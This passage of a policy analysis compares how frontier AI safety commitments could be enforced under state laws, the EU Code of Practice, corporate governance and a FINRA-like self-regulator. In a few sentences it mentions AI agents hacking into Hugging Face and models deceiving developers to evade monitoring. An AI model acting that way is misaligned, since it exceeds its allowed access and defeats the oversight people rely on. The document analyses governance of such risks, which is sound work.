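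New York has copied much of this in its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Governor Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The bill text from the New York State Senate caps penalties at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, including violations of the developer's own framework. Only the state's Attorney General can seek them. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the earlier version allowed $10 million and $30 million. Even those amounts would have been small compared with the gain from an important release.

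New York's law is stronger in one respect, because it bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a leading model in the state unless they file a disclosure statement and pay their share of the new oversight office's costs. The statement mainly covers the company's identity, owners and contacts, and the developer doesn't have to prove that its model is safe, so the requirement is only a little like a licence.

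Both states also punish failure to report a "critical safety incident", though the definition is narrow. Most categories currently require death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. A model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring can also count, if this materially increases catastrophic risk. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that campaigners want the definition to cover hacking by AI agents like the incidents of 2026.

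Federal policy could weaken these laws further. Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* describes a presidential executive order that threatens states with litigation and loss of funding over their AI laws. The order can't repeal those laws, but SB 53, by its own terms, doesn't apply where federal law overrides it.

In November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI to hold it legally responsible for cyberattacks by its agents, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Liability for the damage an AI system causes can exceed a fixed statutory penalty, but it usually requires an injured party. A developer that skipped a biological test would therefore usually avoid liability if nobody was harmed.

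The same week, Governor Gavin Newsom published recommendations for much stronger powers. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that the state would set baseline standards for AI companies instead of leaving them to write their own. State officials could also order a dangerous model shut down at once. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* adds that officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing control. The order would take effect before a court reviewed it, and officials would have to lift it once the danger had passed. The legislature would have to approve all of this, and California has no such power today.

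### The European Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as help with biological weapons. The Act leaves most of the detail to a Code of Practice, published in July 2025. The European Commission's AI Office appointed thirteen independent experts to lead the drafting. About a thousand participants contributed, including developers, academics and campaign groups, and the developers had their own workshops with the drafters. This gave companies a strong influence on the Code but no power to approve the final text.

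Signing is voluntary. A signatory can use the Code to show that it meets the Act's requirements, and the Commission concentrates on whether the signatory follows it. A company that doesn't sign must meet the same requirements and show the Commission that its own methods are adequate. The Commission must take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon all signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

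The Code is therefore not a separate law with its own penalties. If the developer in the opening example signed it and skipped the tests, the Commission would still have to show that the developer had broken the Act. The broken commitment would make that easier, because the developer could no longer cite the Code as proof of compliance. Meta refused to sign the Code but is still bound by the Act, whereas a company can stay outside a purely private charter for good.

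Developers can't rewrite the Code by themselves, but each signatory writes its own safety framework under it, including the risk levels it considers acceptable. Signatories have to send updates to the AI Office within five business days, and the Office can challenge a framework it finds too weak. Changes don't need its approval in advance, so a developer could loosen a threshold and release a model before officials had finished reading the new version.

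The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require a developer to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model's availability in the EU or have it withdrawn. The Commission can fine a developer for refusing access to the model as well as for breaking the safety rules. Fines can reach 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

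Because the maximum fine is a percentage of revenue, the threat is very uneven. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had revenue of about $350 billion in 2024, so 3% would be about $10.5 billion. A specialised AI company with $20 billion in revenue would face at most $600 million, and one with $2 billion would face at most $60 million. All three could build equally dangerous models. The smallest might also gain more from being first, since it has fewer other products to sell.

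The Commission has shown that it will fine large American companies. In September 2025 it fined Google €2.95 billion in a competition case about online advertising. President Trump responded by threatening a trade investigation. That reaction could make officials more cautious about AI fines, particularly for a breach that has not yet hurt anyone.

### Duties inside the company

A developer can also give its own directors the power or duty to put safety first. OpenAI's founders placed its commercial business under a non-profit whose board could dismiss the chief executive and had no duty to investors. On 17 November 2023, the board dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, the company's largest investor, offered them jobs. Employees also risked losing a planned sale of their shares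 that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Within five days, Altman had returned and most of the directors who had removed him had agreed to leave.

The board never accused Altman of breaking a particular safety rule. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said he had given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes on several occasions. A review by the law firm WilmerHale concluded in 2024 that his conduct had not required his removal. The board had clear legal authority, but it could not make its decision last because the employees and the investor could destroy most of the company's value by leaving, and the directors had no comparable threat.

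Another model of this kind is the public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' profits. Anthropic is one, and OpenAI's commercial arm became one in October 2025. Under Delaware law, which governs both, only shareholders can sue if directors fail to weigh the two, so an outside enforcer or an injured citizen cannot. The shareholders who sue must normally hold at least 2% of the shares between them. Courts also defer to directors who made an informed decision without a conflict of interest, so a decision to release a model early would be hard to challenge.

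The attorneys general of Delaware and California had more influence over OpenAI's change of structure because they supervise charities. They agreed not to oppose it in return for several undertakings:

- The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, keeps the power to appoint and remove the commercial company's directors.
- On safety and security, those directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
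- The Foundation's safety committee can require changes to a model or stop its release, even if the company's risk thresholds would allow it.
- The attorneys general receive advance notice of significant changes to these arrangements.

These terms are stronger than an ordinary corporate purpose because the attorneys general can go to court if OpenAI breaks them, and a judge could order the company to comply. The committee can also act before a release, when intervention is most useful. But the attorneys general don't decide whether a particular model is safe. If the committee saw scores of 52 and 47 and honestly decided that no more tests were needed, the attorneys general would have trouble showing that anyone had broken an undertaking.

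The Foundation and the commercial company have mostly the same directors, so the Foundation is less likely to dismiss the company's board over a disputed release. The committee's chair doesn't sit on the commercial board, which gives him some independence. But employees and investors could still turn against a decision to stop a major model, as they turned against the board in November 2023.

### Penalties large enough to deter and mild enough to use

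The table applies the earlier compliance calculation to these penalties. It assumes that the developer gains $500 million by releasing the model 60 days early, and that the enforcer detects and punishes one breach in five. A fine then has to exceed $2.5 billion to deter the developer. The figures for New York and California count the release as one violation.

| Penalty | Who can trigger it | Maximum or example | Expected cost to the developer |
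|---|---|---|---|
| FTC, first deceptive promise | The FTC | Usually an order without a fine | Close to zero |
| FTC, breach of an earlier order | The FTC, through a court case or settlement | $5 billion, as Facebook paid | $1 billion |
| SB 53 | California's Attorney General | $1 million | $200,000 |
| RAISE Act, later violation | New York's Attorney General | $3 million | $600,000 |
| EU fine, turnover of $20 billion | European Commission | $600 million | $120 million |
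| EU fine, turnover of $350 billion | European Commission | $10.5 billion | $2.1 billion |

Only a Facebook-sized penalty or the EU's maximum fine for a very large group would be enough. The specialised company with $20 billion of revenue would comply under European law only if it expected punishment in more than 83% of cases, a rate few regulators achieve. The state penalties are too small to change this decision even if punishment is certain, although a lawsuit brings bad publicity and may force the developer to disclose documents.

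The most expensive measures, which could easily cost a developer billions, are shutdown, withdrawal from the European market and, if customers insist on membership, expulsion. An enforcer would hesitate to use them over two disputed test scores, because businesses, hospitals and government offices may depend on the model by then. California's proposed shutdown power probably wouldn't cover such a dispute.

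A suspension that matches the breach would be easier to use. Suppose the developer skips 60 days of tests and sells the model for 30 days before the enforcer suspends sales until the tests are finished. The model returns to the market on day 90, after 30 days of sales. If the developer had complied, it would have released the model on day 60 and also had 30 days of sales by day 90. If each day of sales is worth the same, the suspension cancels the gain from skipping the tests, however long the enforcer takes to act.

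Suspension deters only if the developer expects it to happen. If the enforcer catches and punishes one breach in five, the suspension would have to last more than 300 days to make early release unprofitable, and an enforcer would again hesitate to impose it. A charter could make suspension automatic once the referee finds a breach, so that nobody has to decide whether the developer deserves it. The developer should still be able to appeal, but the model should stay off the market until the appeal is over. Suspension doesn't work once the developer has published a model's weights, so the enforcer needs the power to stop such releases beforehand.

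## Who oversees the enforcer: the brokerage model and its record

An enforcer that can suspend a model could use that power unfairly against one company, or may be reluctant to use it at all if developers pay for the enforcer. A supervised SRO guards against both by putting a government agency above the enforcer. Most of the American proposals for AI copy this arrangement from FINRA, which answers to the SEC. FINRA and its predecessor have policed brokers since 1939, so their record gives some idea of how well the supervision works.

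### How FINRA works

Federal law requires nearly every firm that sells securities to the public to join FINRA, a private non-profit corporation with about 3,000 member firms. Their fees pay for most of its work. Its board has 10 seats for the industry, 12 for the public and one for the chief executive, according to FINRA. Public governors may not have a material business relationship with a broker. The board appoints them from a nominating committee's list, and nobody may serve more than two three-year terms in a row, according to FINRA's announcement of four new governors.

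The 12 public governors can outvote the industry governors and the chief executive by 12 to 11 if they all vote together, but they lose by the same margin if one of them switches sides.

FINRA carries out thousands of examinations a year, according to The Daily Upside's *Congress Weighs Axing FINRA*. It can make firms and their employees hand over documents and testify under its Rule 8210, and it can bar people who refuse. METR and Redwood had no such power when they investigated OpenAI's agents.

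When examiners find a serious problem, they can refer it to FINRA's enforcement staff. Before bringing charges, the staff tell the firm what they expect to allege and let it respond. Most cases then settle. If a case doesn't settle, a hearing panel decides it, and the firm can appeal to FINRA's National Adjudicatory Council, then to the SEC, and then to a federal court. Penalties range from a censure or fine to suspension and expulsion.

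On appeal, the SEC can reduce or cancel a FINRA penalty but can't increase it, and a customer who thinks FINRA was too lenient has no right to appeal. Appeals therefore do little about lenient decisions, which the SEC has to catch by inspecting FINRA.

### One case from charge to court

FINRA charged Alpine Securities, a small Utah brokerage, in 2019 and sanctioned it in 2022 for alleged misconduct that included unauthorised trading and misuse of client funds, according to The Wealth Advisor's *Appellate Court Blocks FINRA Expelling Alpine Securities*. FINRA's hearing panel ordered the firm's expulsion and told it to stop the misconduct in the meantime. Alpine's appeal within FINRA put the expulsion on hold. The firm also sued, arguing that the Constitution did not allow a private body to hold such power.

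In 2023 FINRA accused Alpine of ignoring the order to stop and began a faster proceeding that could have expelled the firm before the SEC reviewed the decision. A district court refused to intervene. In November 2024 an appeals court partly reversed that ruling, as Wood Smith Henning & Berman's *Challenging FINRA's Authority* recounts. The appeals court let the proceeding continue but barred FINRA from expelling Alpine until the SEC had reviewed the decision or the time for review had run out.

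Alpine was still a FINRA member five years after the original charges. Few firms fight this hard, so this case was unusually slow for FINRA. But an AI developer with billions of dollars at stake would have at least as much reason to fight, and its model would be obsolete by the end of a five-year dispute.

### What the supervisor and the regulator missed

In the early 1990s FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), both owned the Nasdaq stock market and policed the dealers who traded on it. Dealers quoted prices in eighths of a dollar and earned the gap between their buying and selling prices. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz reported that dealers almost never used odd eighths, such as 1/8 or 3/8, for 70 of 100 heavily traded Nasdaq stocks. By quoting only in quarters, the dealers kept the gap at 25 cents or more. On 1,000 shares,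 the gap cost customers at least $250, compared with $125 if it had been one eighth.

Soon after newspapers reported the finding, dealers in several of the largest stocks began using odd eighths. In 1996 the Justice Department brought a competition case against 24 dealers, who settled. The SEC found that NASD had not adequately investigated or enforced some of its rules, and that dealers had unduly influenced its regulatory work, according to Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules Imposed After 1996 SEC Enforcement* (2026). NASD had to accept 14 undertakings, including substantial public representation in its governance and an independent internal audit function. It also agreed to spend an extra $100 million on enforcement over five years, and later sold Nasdaq.

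The SEC responded strongly, but two academics had spotted the pattern before either it or NASD did, using price data that outsiders could obtain. Outsiders have no comparable record of how AI developers run their internal tests, so an industry-wide habit of lax testing could last much longer.

Bernard Madoff's brokerage was a NASD member, and he had chaired Nasdaq. For years he ran a fraud that paid earlier investors with later investors' money. FINRA and NASD examined the brokerage regularly and never found it. A committee of FINRA's board explained in 2009 that FINRA had no authority over his investment advisory business, where the fraud took place, but concluded that examiners had also missed chances to ask about suspicious facts. The SEC did have that authority, but its inspector general found that it had received six substantial complaints and still failed to uncover the scheme, which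 ended when Madoff confessed in December 2008.

If two overseers each missed half of all frauds independently, together they would miss only a quarter. Madoff's case shows why they can miss more than that, since a respected figure with plausible paperwork may fool both. It also shows the danger of giving an overseer too narrow a remit. An AI enforcer with authority only over released models would have no power to examine agents that a developer uses internally, like the ones that broke into Hugging Face.

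The law professor Andrew Tuch reviewed FINRA's disciplinary actions from 2008 to 2013 and found very few against investment bankers, who advise companies on mergers and share sales. Bankers may have received less attention because FINRA's rules and examinations concentrate on firms' dealings with ordinary customers. The low count could also reflect good behaviour, though the period covers the financial crisis and its aftermath.

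More recent critics also find FINRA lenient. Kahn (2026) reports in *A FINRA for AI* that FINRA's former enforcement chief, Brad Bennett, thinks some large brokerages find an occasional multimillion-dollar fine cheaper than complying. FINRA gained the power to label high-risk firms "restricted" but labelled none in the first year. SLCG Economic Consulting, which has an interest because it advises lawyers in securities disputes, counted at least 13 firms it thought deserved the label.

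Member firms have the opposite complaint. In June 2026 FINRA published a report by two outside experts, and many of the report's 24 recommendations answered firms' longstanding objections, according to National Law Review's *FINRA Considers Substantial Changes to Enforcement Program*. The experts wanted FINRA to consult a firm before formally demanding information, and to let a neutral decision-maker hear objections to a demand. This would prevent wasteful requests, but the firm would also learn in advance what investigators were looking for. In an AI case, an enforcer would need to secure the logs before consulting the developer.

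### Why the model survives, and who controls the board

In its 2004 review of self-regulation, the SEC said Congress had chosen it because direct federal regulation of brokers' daily business would have cost too much, overseeing such a complicated trade required people who knew it, and an industry body could demand ethical conduct beyond what the law required. Selig (2026), speaking as chairman of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the futures regulator, made a similar case in *Keynote Remarks At FINRA 2026 Annual Conference*. He said modern markets are too complex, fast and interconnected for government agencies to oversee alone.

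The main alternative is for the SEC to take over FINRA's work, as a bill before Congress proposes. The Daily Upside reports doubts about whether the SEC could handle the work, since hundreds of its employees left in 2025 and it would lose FINRA's income from industry fees. These are good reasons to keep FINRA, but weaker reasons to create a similar body for AI, where no agency depends on one.

The SEC also wants to take some work back. In November 2026 it proposed to take direct control of the Consolidated Audit Trail, a trading database that 29 self-regulatory organisations run jointly. According to National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in*, the SEC thought that spreading control among so many owners had made the system difficult to administer.

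FINRA wants to give the industry a majority on its board. Its chief executive, Robert Cook, called for "more industry voice" in regulation in 2025, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC, FINRA partnership necessary to 'keep a pulse on the market'*. Under the plan FINRA filed in November 2026, industry governors would outnumber public ones by one or two, Bureaucracy Times reports. On the smallest permitted board, seven industry governors could outvote the five public governors and the chief executive combined. FINRA argues that the sale of Nasdaq removed the conflict of interest that prompted the 1996 reforms, and that the SEC and a public-majority audit committee would still protect its independence.

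FINRA correctly says that it no longer owns a market whose dealers it polices. But the SEC imposed the earlier safeguards because the industry had gained influence over its own regulator, and those dealers still pay FINRA's fees. An AI enforcer that starts with a public majority on its board can lose it thirty years later unless the statute requires one.

Even a public majority on a board can be weak. PIABA's *FINRA Governance Review*, by lawyers who represent investors, argues that the industry has substantial control over FINRA even though public governors are in the majority. Writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy warn of "composition drift", in which public members' conflicts of interest change and gradually move a board away from the public's priorities.

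### The case for a supervised SRO in AI

Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, concedes that Congress could give a government agency most of the advantages of a self-regulatory organization (SRO), such as industry funding and faster rulemaking. But he points out that Congress has never done so, while it has repeatedly given those advantages to SROs in finance, energy and horse racing. Pay is the clearest example of such an advantage, because he estimates that a good AI engineer costs about $1 million a year.

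He also expects an industry body to write rules faster and with more expertise. But it would have an incentive to write only the minimum, so he would give the supervising agency the power to demand a rule by a deadline and to impose its own if the response is inadequate. His proposal combines two existing powers. The federal energy regulator can order its electricity self-regulatory organization (SRO) to propose a standard but can't impose consequences for an inadequate response, while the SEC can rewrite an SRO's rules itself.

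Enforcement staff would audit everything from the choice of training data to monitoring after release, and other people would design the tests. Models that a developer uses only internally would also have to pass the tests. The SRO would handle lighter penalties such as extra testing, while the government supervisor would concentrate on suspensions and large fines. A developer could appeal to the SRO's board, then to the supervisor and then to a federal court.

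Thomas expects the SRO to enforce its rules partly because developers want their rivals scrutinized. A second reason is that the supervisor could act directly against a developer or punish the SRO for neglecting its duty. The odd-eighths affair casts some doubt on the first reason, since Nasdaq dealers were competitors but still kept to a habit that benefited them all. AI developers could likewise all prefer a lenient test. The supervisor's power to act directly is therefore the more reliable incentive.

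The table shows what changes when a body with some 3,000 members becomes one with about a dozen.

| Feature | FINRA | AI version | Effect of the smaller membership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry seats | Ten, for some 3,000 firms | Developers elect them | Most developers could hold a seat and vote on direct rivals |
| Funding | Members' fees | A levy on computing providers | One large payer could have far more influence |
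| Expulsion | Customers can move to another broker | Exclusion from the US market | Could remove a large part of the supply |
| Examiners' experience | Thousands of examinations a year | A few companies and models | Little basis for judging what is normal |

Thomas proposes the levy to solve the funding problem. Computing providers would pass the cost on to all their customers, including companies that run foreign or open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download), so no single developer could threaten to stop paying. The statute would set upper and lower limits on the levy. The levy would dilute developers' influence less than it seems to, because Google, Microsoft and Amazon sell computing and also build leading models.

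Independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three, serve staggered terms of more than four years, and be removable only by the board. Thomas wants each new independent governor to win majorities among both the industry governors and the sitting independents, so that companies respect the people judging them. This gives developers a veto over the governors meant to outvote them, so a candidate with a record of strict findings might never get a seat. The supervisor couldn't appoint such a candidate itself, though it could reject a weak one.

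*Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model for Frontier AI*, a summary of Thomas's earlier proposal, responds to the concern about capture by arguing that technology companies already influence policy through opaque lobbying. It says an SRO would replace this with a formal process in which the government and outsiders have a role. Outsiders could see more of what developers asked for, but nothing would stop the companies from also lobbying the supervisor and Congress.

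### Three objections to copying FINRA

Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, accepts that an SRO could do part of the job. In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (2026), published by the Roosevelt Institute, he argues that it can't replace public oversight, and that badly designed rules could lock in a system that benefits a few incumbents and their investors. Thomas also wants a government supervisor with powers of its own, so he and Steele differ mainly on the order in which to set up private and public oversight. A private body can open within months, while legislation may take years, and a government that sees the private body working may never pass it. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, made a related demand for a precise timetable for making Hassabis's voluntary scheme mandatory, Kahn reports.

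Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy think a better board would not be enough. They would keep AI companies' money out of the work of defining "safe" and "tested", and have independent institutions evaluate the models, such as the research organisation RAND for national-security expertise and the Center for Democracy & Technology for civil rights. Companies would commit several years of money and guarantee access to their models, including unreleased ones, in the same agreement, so that a developer unhappy with a finding couldn't quietly withdraw one and keep the other. This would reduce the referee problem more than extra public seats on the board would, but in their Council on Foreign Relations article they don't say who would punish a breach.

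The Cato Institute expects any AI version of FINRA to gradually become a federal agency. In the 1930s, SEC chairman William O. Douglas wanted the stock exchanges to lead while the government kept a "shotgun" behind the door. Self-regulation fell short often enough that Congress greatly expanded the SEC's powers in 1975. Cato argues that a private body under loose government control uses public power without enough accountability, while one under tight control acquires the procedures and delays that self-regulation was supposed to avoid.

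It proposes several specialised bodies instead, each under an agency with expertise in the subject. One for cyber risks would answer to the federal cybersecurity agency, and one for biological risks to the health department. CAISI would set a common minimum and decide which models count as frontier. Private bodies could write standards and run tests, but an agency would have to make any decision to punish a developer or block a release, or promptly review it before it took effect.

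Specialists would probably write better biological tests than a general regulator. But one model can create both biological and cyber risks, so its developer would face several bodies with different deadlines. It is also unclear which existing agency would oversee tests for a model that deceives its own developer. The audit trail with 29 owners shows how shared responsibility can go wrong, although Cato's bodies would share less because each would control its own tests.

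### Government power in private hands

Under the private nondelegation doctrine, American courts allow a private body to help regulate only if a government agency keeps the final authority to approve, reject or modify what the body does, as Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2024) explains. In *Alpine*, the appeals court thought FINRA probably failed this test when it claimed the power to expel a firm before the SEC could review the decision. Virtually every firm has to belong to FINRA, so expulsion amounts to removal from the industry.

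The ruling was preliminary and narrow. According to the Yale Journal on Regulation, the court treated immediate expulsion differently from other penalties because a firm would have to close its securities business, and a later victory at the SEC couldn't undo that. A fine can be repaid. An AI law could therefore probably let an SRO order extra tests at once, but an order that would put a developer out of business would need government review first. Suspending one model falls between the two. The safest course would be for the SRO to recommend a suspension and a government official to sign it within a day or two.

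Congress has already changed the law governing one SRO to satisfy this doctrine. In 2022 an appeals court struck down the law that gave a national horse-racing regulator its powers because the supervising agency, the FTC, couldn't modify the regulator's rules. Congress gave the FTC that power within weeks, though challenges to the regulator's enforcement powers continued.

Morgan (2026), writing for the Washington Legal Foundation in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, argues more broadly that FINRA itself is unconstitutional. In Morgan's view, people who exercise real executive power must be officers appointed under the Constitution's Appointments Clause and removable by the president, and FINRA's examiners and enforcers meet neither requirement. The court in *Alpine* did not decide this question, and the foundation is pressing the argument in another case, *Kielczewski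 v. SEC*. The foundation's confidence that there can't be a FINRA for AI therefore goes beyond what courts have held.

Morgan's objection is still a problem for Thomas, who values the SRO's board because the president couldn't remove its members. If the courts accepted the objection, the board would either lose that protection or have to give its coercive powers to officials the president can dismiss. A voluntary body avoids this problem because developers submit to it by contract, so it exercises no delegated government power.

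### Competitors who agree to slow down

A voluntary body has a different legal problem, which is competition law. The main American statute, the Sherman Act, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and companies harmed by one can sue for three times their losses. Courts usually weigh the benefits of a shared technical standard against its harm to competition. They are much less tolerant when rivals agree to set prices or limit what they sell.

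Suppose five developers agree to run the same biological test before release. Each can still release its model when it likes after passing, so the agreement should be fairly easy to defend. Agreeing to test models that fail for an extra two months is riskier, but it has a clear safety purpose and depends on a measured result. If the five just agree that nobody will release a new model before June, they have limited supply, and customers could argue that they paid more for older products.

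Good intentions may not make such an agreement legal. In 1978 an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence, holding that the association couldn't justify the ban by claiming that competition itself was harmful. Developers who defended an agreement to slow down by saying that racing is dangerous would be making a similar argument.

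Government supervision also helps with competition law. In 1975 the Supreme Court protected the New York Stock Exchange's fixed commissions from competition law because Congress had given the SEC authority over them. Similar protection for AI would be uncertain until a court ruled, so Thomas wants Congress to exempt safety coordination explicitly. He suggests that until Congress does, the president sponsor a voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act, which gives companies some protection from competition claims when they cooperate on national defence. An exemption should cover only named safety measures, because otherwise developers could discuss prices or divide up customers at the same meetings.

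### Would incumbents use the rules against rivals?

Established companies have used standards this way before. In 1980, makers of steel electrical conduit tried to keep plastic conduit out of an influential American building code. They recruited about 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and vote at its annual meeting, where the plastic product lost by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988, eight years after the vote, that competition law applied to what the steel conduit makers had done, and the manufacturer of the plastic product won its case.

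FINRA's own record is less clear. According to The Daily Upside's *Why FINRA Might Overhaul Its Arbitration System* (2026), FINRA brought 103 formal actions in 2025 against firms with 150 or fewer representatives, up 27% from the year before, although its total fell by 127. Small firms have long complained of harsher treatment, but they make up most of FINRA's membership, so the count alone doesn't show bias. The one-year change could also reflect which cases were ready that year.

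For AI, the usual reply is that small developers would be exempt. Thomas would initially cover any developer with a model trained on at least 10²⁶ calculations, which only a handful of models exceed. His point that compliance adds little to the cost of computing will become less true as computing gets cheaper. A chip that does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second would take about 69 million hours to complete such a training run, which would cost roughly $140 million at $2 an hour. If compliance costs $20 million per model, it adds about 14%. Once computing costs a quarter as much, the same run costs $35 million and compliance adds 57%.

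The threshold therefore has to rise or be replaced by a test of what models can do. Thomas leaves that decision to the government supervisor, because incumbents would otherwise decide what burdens their competitors face. A capability test could still cover a small company with an efficient and dangerous model, and it should, because a pathogen designed with that model would be just as harmful as one designed with a large company's model. Publicly funding the tests would be a better way to help such a company than exempting it.

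Open-weight developers have a stronger complaint, because some rules depend on more control over released models than these developers have. A duty to monitor every user, for example, would rule out open release. Thomas would have the supervisor write the rules for these models and keep a registry of versions that have passed tests at public expense. Companies that run a registered model would have to declare that they had not weakened its safeguards.

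This keeps closed-model developers from directly writing their open rivals' rules. But the companies deploying open-weight models would have no part in the SRO, and the supervisor would probably rely on the SRO's expertise when deciding which tests those models must pass. Hassabis's proposal to give open-source representatives board seats would let them object earlier, though they wouldn't be able to win a vote with only a few seats.

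A right to challenge the rule itself would help more. American securities law already forbids FINRA's rules from burdening competition unless the burden is necessary or appropriate to the law's purposes, and the SEC has to consider this when it reviews them. An AI statute could let excluded companies object on the same ground and require the supervisor to respond. If members proposed a test that only one of them had built, they would have to show that no cheaper test would catch the same danger, or make the test available to everyone.

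## One disputed release under five designs

This case is invented. On a Monday, a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion learns that its finished model has failed a biological-weapons test that its charter requires before release. The model completed 58 of 100 tasks, above the threshold of 50, so the charter now requires 60 more days of safety tests. The developer had planned to release the model the following Monday, a week before a rival launches a comparable one. The delay would cost it $500 million.

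The developer can wait, release the model without telling anyone the score, or amend the test so that 58 counts as a pass. In the earlier compliance model, p is the chance the enforcer learns of a breach, e is the chance it then acts, S is the loss it imposes and A is the cost of amending the rule. We assume the developer cares only about money.

### The White House Accord

Under the Accord, the people who run the company's internal controls learn of the score on Monday. They should tell the board committee, but the four layers don't require anyone to tell the external auditor before the release. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord has no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method, so the auditor would start from whatever test the company uses.

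Management decides what to do, and the committee oversees it. In the text that The Western Journal quotes, the signatories promised that companies would resolve problems "promptly", but they set no deadline. Management could add a filter that blocks some biology questions, call the problem resolved and release the model on schedule. A stubborn committee could insist on the 60 days, which is the Accord's best chance of working. If the committee gives way, nobody outside the company can impose a penalty.

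Management could also raise the threshold to 60 on Tuesday, and the auditor would then find that the controls were working as intended.

### An industry authority without a supervisor

The companies planning the Standards Authority for Frontier AI have not published its rules or penalties. This example assumes that a certified outside tester runs the biological test and sends the score to the Authority, and that a board of the three founding companies then decides how to respond.

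The Authority would know about the failure within a day or two. But one of its three board members is the rival that is about to launch, and it gains if the developer has to wait. If the developer and the rival both recuse themselves, the one remaining company decides alone. And a hearing with 14 days' notice would end after both models had reached the market.

The Authority could withdraw its certificate. If cautious customers then took $100 million of business elsewhere, and the Authority learned of 80% of breaches and acted on half of those, the expected loss would be $40 million.

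An amendment needs another founder's vote. The rival would normally refuse, but if its own model had scored 55, both companies would gain from a threshold of 60. The developer could then get its amendment for perhaps $60 million in negotiation and bad press. No official could stop this bargain under the current plan, though some company representatives still hope for a relationship with the US government, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*.

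### A developer's framework backed by state law

The developer would breach California or New York law if it skipped a test that its framework requires. But the failed test would probably not count as a reportable "critical safety incident", so the state's Attorney General would most likely learn of it from a whistleblower. Reporting duties differ considerably between jurisdictions. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* says that OpenAI told the European Union's AI Office about the Hugging Face breach. It adds that recent assessments suggest American state laws may be ill-equipped for such events.

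A court would decide the case, probably months or years after the release. California's maximum penalty for one violation is $1 million. If the Attorney General learned of 40% of breaches and won half of those cases, the expected penalty per breach would be at most $200,000.

The developer could also raise its threshold, release the model on schedule and publish its reasons within 30 days. If this cost $10 million, a secret release would be slightly more profitable, though a real company would probably pay that to stay within the law. As in the earlier calculation, a $5 billion penalty would only push the developer into raising its threshold, which would still gain it $490 million.

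In June 2026, OpenAI proposed a federal version of these laws that would override the state ones. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would have to evaluate leading models before release. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that CAISI could not block a release, and that the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. In this case, CAISI might know about the 58 before the launch and still be unable to stop it. Khan also warns that Congress could override the state laws years before CAISI has working methods for some of the risks. Eight days after OpenAI's proposal, Anthropic published one that would let the government block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed.

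### A supervised SRO with compulsory membership

Suppose Congress creates a self-regulatory organisation like the one Thomas proposes, and the organisation's own staff test every leading model before release. They see the score on Monday. By Wednesday they can recommend holding the model back, and an official at the supervising agency can sign an order to do so. This is the first of the five designs in which an outsider can act before the release.

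The developer might still release a version it had never submitted. If the SRO found out, it would suspend the model until the 60 days of tests were complete, which would cost the developer $500 million, and the government would fine the developer $1 billion. With p at 0.9 and e at 0.7, the expected loss is $945 million, so a secret release doesn't pay.

Whether the developer waits then depends on how the SRO changes its tests. If enough members wanted a looser test, the SRO could use Thomas's fast track to raise the threshold to 60 on Thursday, and the developer could release the model the next Monday. The developer would gain $460 million, at a cost of $40 million in lobbying and bad press. If a new threshold applied only to models that had not yet taken the old test, changing it would not help the developer, which would wait.

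A supervisor with the SEC's power to rewrite an SRO's rules could impose that condition itself. It could also press for the condition informally, as the Cato Institute (2026) says the SEC has done with the bodies it oversees.

### A state regulator

The European Commission could test this model or have it withdrawn, but it would need a reason to look at it, such as a complaint or a gap in the developer's paperwork. A contested case could easily take longer than the two weeks before the rival's launch, so the Commission would probably decide after the release.

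The maximum fine for this developer is 3% of revenue, or $600 million. If Europe provides a quarter of its business, withdrawing from that market for a year would cost roughly another $760 million, which brings S to $1.36 billion. With p at 0.8 and e at 0.5, the expected loss is $544 million, and the developer does slightly better by waiting.

Amending its framework wouldn't help the developer, which would have to send the new version to the AI Office within five business days. The Commission could still decide that releasing the model broke the AI Act. Because the amendment would alert the officials who could punish the release, p would rise to 1 and the expected loss to $680 million.

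However, the developer could comply in Europe and release the model everywhere else. Delaying only the European release would cost it $125 million, and it would keep the other $375 million. Someone outside Europe could then use the model to help make a pathogen, and an outbreak could spread into the EU.

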